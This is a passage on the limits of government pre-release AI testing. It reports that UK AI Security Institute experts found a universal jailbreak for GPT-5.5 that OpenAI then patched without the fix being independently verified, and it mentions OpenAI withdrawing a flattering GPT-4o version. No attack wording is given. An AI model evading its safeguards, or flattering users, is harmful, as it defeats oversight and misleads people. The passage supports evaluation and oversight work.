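Corrections also need testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards in general. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix for serious cyber misuse. But the institute could not properly test the final version before the model came out, so it couldn't establish whether the correction worked, even though it had found the problem in time.

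These difficulties are less serious for a developer that keeps the model on its own servers, because it can watch how people use the model and change the safeguards when someone finds a new jailbreak, just as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Testing before release only has to catch the abilities that could do great harm before the developer can react. For a model with published weights, testing has to catch every ability that matters, including those other people will bring out later with better prompts and more training.
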